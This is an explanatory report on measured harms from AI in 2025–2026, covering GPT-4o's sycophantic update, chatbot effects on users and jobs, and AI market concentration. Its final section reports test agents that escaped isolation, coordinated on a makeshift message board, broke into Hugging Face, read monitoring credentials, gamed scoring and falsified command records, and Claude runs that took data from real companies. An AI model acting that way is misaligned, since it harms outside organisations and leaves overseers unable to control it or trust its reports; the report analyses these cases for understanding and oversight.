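In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. On Thursday 24 April it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it had finished by Friday. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

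OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the use of user feedback in training. Developers score a model's answers during training on several things at once, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI did not report a test in which it removed only the thumbs-up score, so how much that score contributed is unknown.

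Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version of its model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it went by the users' reactions. A controlled comparison can thus favour a harmful product if it measures approval and the harm comes from pleasing people too much.

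OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, and promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural faults block a release. It was probably able to act quickly largely because the fault was so obvious. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, the change would not have stood out at any one time.

### Rare signs, many people

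Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious distress. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to the following numbers of people.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Estimated fall in responses that broke OpenAI's guidelines |
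|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers should not be added up.

These figures are also fragile, because when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the cases a detector flags. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system finds 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995, its total will be 7 in 10,000, which is the published figure, but nearly half of those will be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

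The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about one American adult in twenty reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, and some of those people will talk to a chatbot about it. To find out whether the chatbot makes them better or worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who do not use one, and OpenAI's post has no such comparison group. The post also gives only a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether the shares are rising.

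There is better evidence of improvement, though it concerns the model's answers rather than users' health. The reductions in the table are OpenAI's own estimates, comparing an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Any two of them agreed on a response only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the new model probably did give fewer bad responses. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests it requires for future models before release.

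### Letting the model decide

Besides causing distress, a chatbot might harm even healthy users by leading them to stop thinking for themselves. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Claude models graded the conversations, so no researcher had to read private messages. The models checked whether Claude might give the user a false picture of reality, make moral judgements in the user's place, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. The first was the most common in its severe form, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, users described being followed by intelligence agencies and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In other conversations,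 people asked Claude to write complete messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

These are conversations that could mislead someone. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had written, appeared in 0.018 per cent. The true rates may be higher, since people who come to regret a message don't always tell the chatbot. The grading was also imprecise. The models' grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe.

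The trend in potentially harmful conversations is harder to interpret than their overall rate. Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, so to study the year to the end of 2025, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose, most sharply around June. It rose even within topics such as relationships and health, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

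A change in who leaves ratings could explain the rise in the share of troubling conversations. Of 1,000 rated conversations, say 30 are troubling and 200 are complaints about broken code. If a better model fixes the code and those 200 people stop leaving ratings, the troubling share rises from 3 to 3.75 per cent, although the number is still 30. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim to know the cause.

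Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave troubling conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This held even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, though not when they showed regret. OpenAI had added the same signal to GPT-4o's training, and in both cases it favoured the wrong responses. Sharma and colleagues then tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over, choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often it did so. Anthropic's scoring was therefore safer than raw user approval, but it did not correct the problem.

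The study did not compare Claude's advice with human advice. Friends also take sides in a quarrel, write each other's break-up messages and call somebody's boyfriend a narcissist. But one company's training shapes Claude's advice in millions of such conversations, so a bias that would be harmless in one friend could shift a whole population slightly in the same direction. The study covered only single conversations, so it could not follow a person from one to the next or measure such a shift.

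### Fewer first jobs

The evidence on jobs is better in one respect, because it includes people whom AI should have affected less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and tracks employment in them from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

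Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent. Employers were hiring fewer young people but were not dismissing them faster.

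Pandemic-era remote work could also explain the decline. A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the share of hires that went to junior staff. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

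The two explanations are hard to separate because they mostly apply to the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, and electricians rank near the bottom for both. Jobs such as bank teller and receptionist help separate the explanations, because language models could do much of the work but people can't do it from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. They then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and judged seniority by position and work history, while the payroll study used age.

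Education weakens the case for AI as the cause more than remote work does. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using estimates from Brynjolfsson and colleagues that account for other differences between the two groups. The ranges come from the standard errors they report.

| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | 95% range |
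|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All of these | −8 | −19 to +3 |

It is not clear which row to believe. If graduates' jobs suffered for a reason unrelated to AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, accounting for education removes an error. But if AI replaces exactly what people learn at university, accounting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

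Timing is another difficulty, because junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that AI-exposed occupations boomed relative to others in 2020 and had lost those gains by November 2022. They argue that a mere return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap kept widening for more than three years.

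The effect may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the fifths of jobs most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the payroll sample, which over-represents large firms. In a national survey it was only 2 points, which is too small to rule out no gap at all. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose for young people without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. That comparison is also imperfect, because some jobs that need no degree, such as customer service, are highly exposed to AI. One economist quoted in 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* calls the research "collectively inconclusive".

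This is nonetheless the nearest thing so far to a measured, growing harm from the spread of AI. The gap is measured against a comparison group, it has widened, and no employer or government has closed it, but it is uncertain whether AI causes it. If employers do stop training beginners, they will run short of experienced staff some years later, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict. That would happen even if remote work were the cause, though the remedy would then be better supervision of people working from home and would not involve AI.

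### The elections that were supposed to go wrong

Fake videos and automated propaganda did not mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections, although many people had expected them to. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year, which the magazine WIRED had collected. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the others would have been cheap to make without AI. A small effect on voters could have gone unnoticed, because nobody could compare these elections with identical ones held without AI.

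The precautions that election officials and AI companies took should not be credited for this, because fake material may simply persuade few people who do not already agree with it. The forecast was also about forged evidence, while later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long conversations full of factual claims are more persuasive, at least for a while. The November 2026 elections are the first nationwide American elections since those experiments.

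### Separate accidents or one decline?

AI incident databases are an unreliable guide to trends in harm because most of them depend on news reports. The count can rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it or because more journalists write about it. One entry may concern a single person or, as with the GPT-4o update, a product with 500 million users. The slowest harms, such as firms hiring fewer graduates, may never be recorded because newspapers don't report individual decisions not to hire.

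A rising number of victims is not enough to support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, in which each harm leaves society less able to deal with the next. At a constant rate of 0.15 per cent, ChatGPT's growth from 500 million to 800 million weekly users would raise the number of people with explicit signs of suicidal planning from 750,000 to 1.2 million, without the chatbot becoming any worse. A crisis helpline would have to cope with the larger number, but the increase alone would not show that earlier harms had weakened society's ability to respond.

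Measuring recovery time can show whether failures are separate accidents or are doing cumulative damage. Suppose a supplier releases one bad update every year. If its customers are back to normal after five days each time, the failures are separate accidents. If recovery takes five days the first year, ten the next and twenty the year after, because fewer of the customers' staff can work without the product, damage is accumulating even though the updates are no worse. The GPT-4o episode provides only one observation, the date OpenAI restored the old model, which doesn't show how users fared afterwards.

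The harms would also have to worsen one another. Researchers could follow the same people for several years to see whether those who fail to find a first job rely more on chatbots, and whether heavy reliance then makes them less likely to look for work or to trust a court. None of the studies above can answer this, because they use either payroll records or chatbot conversations and don't link the two for the same person.

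There is no established measure of society's resilience in the sense Kasirzadeh's theory requires. As a practical substitute, hospitals, banks and tax offices could switch off their AI systems for a day each year, much as many hospitals already test their backup generators, and record how much of their normal work they still get done. The first drill would have to come soon, while most of these organisations still employ people who did the work before AI. Without that baseline, a later decline would be hard to detect.

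## Data on how concentrated the AI industry is

An AI supplier's failure does less harm if its customers can switch to another supplier. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

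Measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. A company that sells half of all AI coding assistants adds 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that market. If the market is defined as all business software and the company has 2 per cent of it, the company adds 4 points. Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent. If too many customers would leave, the authorities widen the definition. This test is hard to apply to chatbots because most people use them for free.

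The table uses five definitions of the market. The chip estimate comes from Epoch AI, the cloud figures from the analysts Synergy Research Group and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the chatbot shares from Similarweb, which tracks web traffic. The shares for business use appear in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) and match a July 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

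| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips, early 2026 | Nvidia about 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide, late 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | About 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure in Britain, CMA report of 2025 | Amazon and Microsoft 30–40% each | At least 1,800 |
| Business use of language models, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | At least 2,049 |
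| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | ChatGPT about 65%, Gemini about 22% | At least 4,700 |

### Chips and data centres

Concentration is greatest at the start of the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, so that market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, the maximum. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

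Nvidia's customers also depend on its software. Many developers program its chips with CUDA, a platform that works only on Nvidia chips, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. Nvidia counted four million CUDA developers in 2023.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips, but when the FTC reported in January 2025, customers could only rent them through the cloud. If such chips make up 30 of the 40 percentage points held by Nvidia's competitors, counting only chips for sale would raise Nvidia's share from 60 to 86 per cent and put the index above 7,300. Nvidia would seem twice as dominant because the market was defined more narrowly, even with no change in sales.

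Cloud computing is above or below the 1,800 line depending on whether the market is Britain or the world. In July 2025 the CMA reported that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switch supplier each year, and said it should consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether both companies' cloud services should come under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms. Both inquiries cover cloud computing in general, so they provide little evidence about how many companies can supply the huge clusters of chips that frontier developers need.

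Those clusters are so expensive that even the richest companies now borrow to build them. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects the seven largest AI firms to owe more than $800 billion by the end of 2026. Their other obligations, such as leases and energy contracts, could reach $3 trillion. *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* (Asianet Newsable) cautions about comparing the two figures, because firms usually report the obligations without discounting payments due years from now. The $3 trillion is also a maximum, not an expected loss.

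### Developers and their backers

The companies that own the data centres also own part of the leading developers. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the developers promised to spend billions on their backers' cloud services. Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested in it.

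The FTC staff obtained internal documents from all five companies. One cloud company wrote that its risk was small because, if the developer failed, the company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. One agreement effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model before the model was available on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on the boards of both companies.

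The concentration index does not account for such ties. It is 2,500 when four developers each have a quarter of the market. If one company controlled two of them, the index should be 3,750. If a backer had some influence over two of them but controlled neither, the right figure would be somewhere in between, but it is hard to say where.

Competition authorities have had similar trouble. The CMA examined all three partnerships and closed each case without a full merger investigation. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. The FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, did not define a market, and relied on company documents only up to September 2024. Their report is good evidence of how the partnerships work, but it does not measure whether they raised prices or kept rivals out.

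Control of an AI developer can be more concentrated than its ownership. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* describes a single special share that gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes. A separate trust elects most of the board. Public shareholders would therefore have little say in whether to delay or release a dangerous model.

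Anthropic's customers also have some power over it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than a tenth. Losing one of those five would hurt Anthropic's business, but a small buyer has little chance of negotiating better terms.

### Money that goes round

In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10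 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic has to get at least half of the $30 billion from elsewhere, since the two companies are investing at most $15 billion.

Barr discussed the practice in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. He said large cloud companies and chipmakers had invested over $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. Richter quotes him as calling this a small part of the investors' balance sheets but "critical" for the recipients. The recipients will eventually need paying customers to replace this investment.

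Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that computing cost it 55 per cent of revenue in that half-year, down from 201 per cent a year before. The same article cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. That is about $81 billion a year, two and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half rate. Some of the agreements are conditional, so it may end up paying less.

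Large companies also guarantee the resale value of chips that weaker firms offer lenders as security. Suppose a chipmaker promises that chips bought for $10 billion will fetch at least $6 billion. If they fetch $2 billion, it owes the lenders $4 billion, probably at a time when few people want its new chips either. Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses than about investors who had borrowed to buy shares and might all have to sell at once. A slump would probably also concentrate the industry further, because weaker firms' borrowing costs have already risen sharply and the survivors could buy failed firms' data centres cheaply.

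### Chatbots and agents

Anyone can build an application on someone else's model. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, runs a voice assistant on a model it rents through Amazon. A concentration index for all applications would mean little, because a legal assistant does not compete with a coding tool.

General chatbots compete with each other, and concentration among them has fallen. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits dropped from about 87 per cent in January 2025 to 65 per cent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 6 to 22 per cent. These changes lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration from about 7,600 to 4,700. Google, an established company, gained the most. Website visits leave out phone apps and assistants inside other products, where Google and Meta are strong.

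Personal agents are a newer product. Von Thun names six, from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop their own models. He says the larger companies restrict rivals' access to their platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was restricting competing AI assistants' access to WhatsApp.

### Rivals that keep overtaking each other

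Other figures make the industry look highly competitive. The top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

Open-weight models lag the best closed models by about four months. This limits how much a developer can charge for older capabilities, because any cloud company can run an open model that matches them. Prices stay limited in this way only as long as somebody keeps releasing free models that are expensive to train. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of models trained on a stronger model's answers.

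The price of using a model with a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's AI Index of 2025 found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs are falling too. If a supplier's cost drops from $10 to $1 and its price from $12 to $3, customers pay 75 per cent less while the markup rises from 20 per cent to 200 per cent. Customers' bills don't necessarily shrink either. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. That could mean they are getting nine times the value or that they are finding it harder to leave.

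Federal Reserve Governor Barr said at Yale on 12 November 2026 that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, according to the Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. He thought small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. But he also said the leading firms' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, because AI favours the firms with the most data and computing power. He feared that a few firms' owners would take most of the gains while labour's share of national income, already at a record low of 52.8 per cent, kept falling. That share has been falling since 2001, so AI cannot have started the decline.

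Competition can make an industry more concentrated. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton considered industries where customers strongly prefer the better product. Firms in these industries compete by spending more on research or advertising before they sell anything. When the market grows, each firm spends more, so a larger market may not support more firms. Boeing and Airbus compete for every large order, but a market split equally between two firms still scores 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, where a monopoly scores 10,000.

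The market for business use of AI models fits this pattern. OpenAI had 50 per cent of it in 2023, which alone added 2,500 points to the index. By mid-2025 OpenAI had lost half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it, but the index was still above 2,000. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures estimated shares of spending at 40 per cent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google, which gives an index of at least 2,770. Many businesses had switched suppliers, but mostly among these three companies.

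Anthropic had only $41 million in revenue in 2023, and its growth since then shows that a small firm can still become a leading AI company. But it raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and a start-up that neither wanted to back would have had a much harder time.

Close competition may be bad for safety, even though it is good for customers. Armstrong and his co-authors modelled a race in which a leader takes more risks when it knows that a rival is close behind. A market where the lead changes every seven weeks is close to that situation.

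### Failing together

A second supplier protects customers less if its model makes the same mistakes as the first supplier's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies.

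A hospital that uses one model to check another also needs to know how often both are wrong, because disagreement between the models won't alert staff when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model errs in 10 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and the checker is right in nine of every ten cases the first model gets wrong. If the models tend to err on the same difficult patients and are both wrong in 6 per cent of cases, the checker is right in only four of every ten of those the first model gets wrong.

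Part of the correlation between models' errors may come from faulty test questions. Researchers who rechecked MMLU, a popular test, estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contained errors. If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they will appear to share a mistake. This matters most for the best models, which make few real mistakes. Using a measure that allows for differences in accuracy, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that errors become more alike as models improve. That measure does not correct for faulty answer keys, so a better test would use real decisions whose outcomes are known.

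Competing models can also fail together because they rely on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, and it took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. An office that used ChatGPT and kept Claude in reserve could have lost both, although they would be separate suppliers in an index of model suppliers.

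A month earlier, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia had disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and Britain's tax authority. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore normal service. Neither outage began with a mistake by a language model, and neither caused lasting damage on a large scale. They are evidence that a fault at one supplier can disrupt many services, but not that societies are getting worse at recovering.

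Barr worries about faster failures in finance. If many traders use similar models with the same flaw, they might all sell at once. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports his concern that agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run. An agent could pick up a rumour and move a customer's savings in seconds, which may take a person hours. These are warnings, and the outages above don't show how likely either event is.

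### Market power and political power

A company can have a small market share and still be indispensable to a government. Suppose a developer has 5 per cent of all sales, which adds just 25 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, but an army's planning software runs only on its model. Measuring how common such dependence is would require governments to publish which models each department relies on and how long it would take to replace them.

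Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. These sums don't show what the donors got in return.

Researchers could follow specific bills and compare lawmakers who received money from the AI industry with similar lawmakers who did not. Even this method would miss the influence of a company that never has to lobby because officials drop a proposal once they realise their own departments could not function without its model.

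## Incidents and company decisions in 2026

Nobody can predict from market shares how a company will behave when one of its models does something dangerous, or when caution would reduce its sales. In 2026 several developers faced both situations in public. Their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training, and the companies then had to decide how much work to stop and for how long. Anthropic also disagreed with the US government over how the armed forces may use its models.

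### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had set the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

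The agents could discuss them because they had turned a shared internal service into a message board. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent got the code, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. In their written reasoning, the reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent got the code, so the attack could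 not have raised their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. The dates below come from its own account, except for the 27 June alarm, which Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff decide that the test can continue |
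| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the message board, and restarts its tests. The agents set up a new board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

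OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents' role in an attack that the victim had already made public. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of their role when it asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and was told that they no longer worked.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California's attorney general says the events took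 up two weeks of the Hugging Face security team's time. The damage was modest compared with a catastrophe, but a system with credentials for the tool that monitors it might be able to make itself much harder to stop.

Some agents refused to take part and a few tried to stop private data from spreading, so they did not behave as if they shared a single plan. One hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company, then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, although in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they had falsified the record of what a command did. All of these were simple trials that a reader would easily spot.

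### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment had left the connection open.

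In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

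The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The unreleased model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond more appropriately, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases that were not designed as a comparison.

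Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims differ from its developer's. Its contrast with OpenAI is partly fair, because Claude used a connection that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents forced their way out. But the misconfigured test explains only how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, not why it took the data. By then, the model had either stopped believing in the simulation or decided that a real company must be part of the exercise.

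On 6 August, Meta disclosed a similar case in which one of its models got onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. The Decoder writes that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Canadian developer Cohere claimed that a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions that claim but does not say whether anyone has confirmed it.

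### A dangerous model or a careless test?

The attack on Hugging Face supports the threshold view in two ways. First, OpenAI had checked its isolated computers beforehand, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, which a weaker model would probably have failed to do. Second, OpenAI never intended to release the model that caused most of the damage, so the harm did not depend on customers or on any institution that relied on the model.

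Model size alone does not explain what happened. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, yet Greenblatt attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood named the main model the "highly-persistent internal model", and persistence may explain the difference. But the comparison is rough, because the 5 per cent also depends on how many agents of each kind were running and how much computing power they had.

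Anthropic's cases don't fit the threshold view well, because Claude used basic techniques against poorly protected systems and discovered no complex flaws. A model can do harm without exceptional ability if its operators tell it to attack, leave a connection open and don't monitor it.

OpenAI also had precautions that it did not use. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The company already used monitors to read agents' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

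Both companies say they remove safeguards in such tests to find out what the underlying model can do. That is a good reason to leave out filters and standing instructions, which change how a model behaves, but not to leave out a monitor, which can watch the model and alert someone without affecting its behavior.

The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that one agent in 100 would attack an outside system and that safeguards cut this to one in 10,000. In a group of 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one attacks falls from near certainty to 11 per cent. If that agent can post its discovery where hundreds of others will read it, as happened in July, the number of attackers may fall by much less than a factor of 100.

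Training was partly at fault. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and was sometimes rewarded. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high score. This is a small, real example of the pursuit of measurable scores that Christiano feared.

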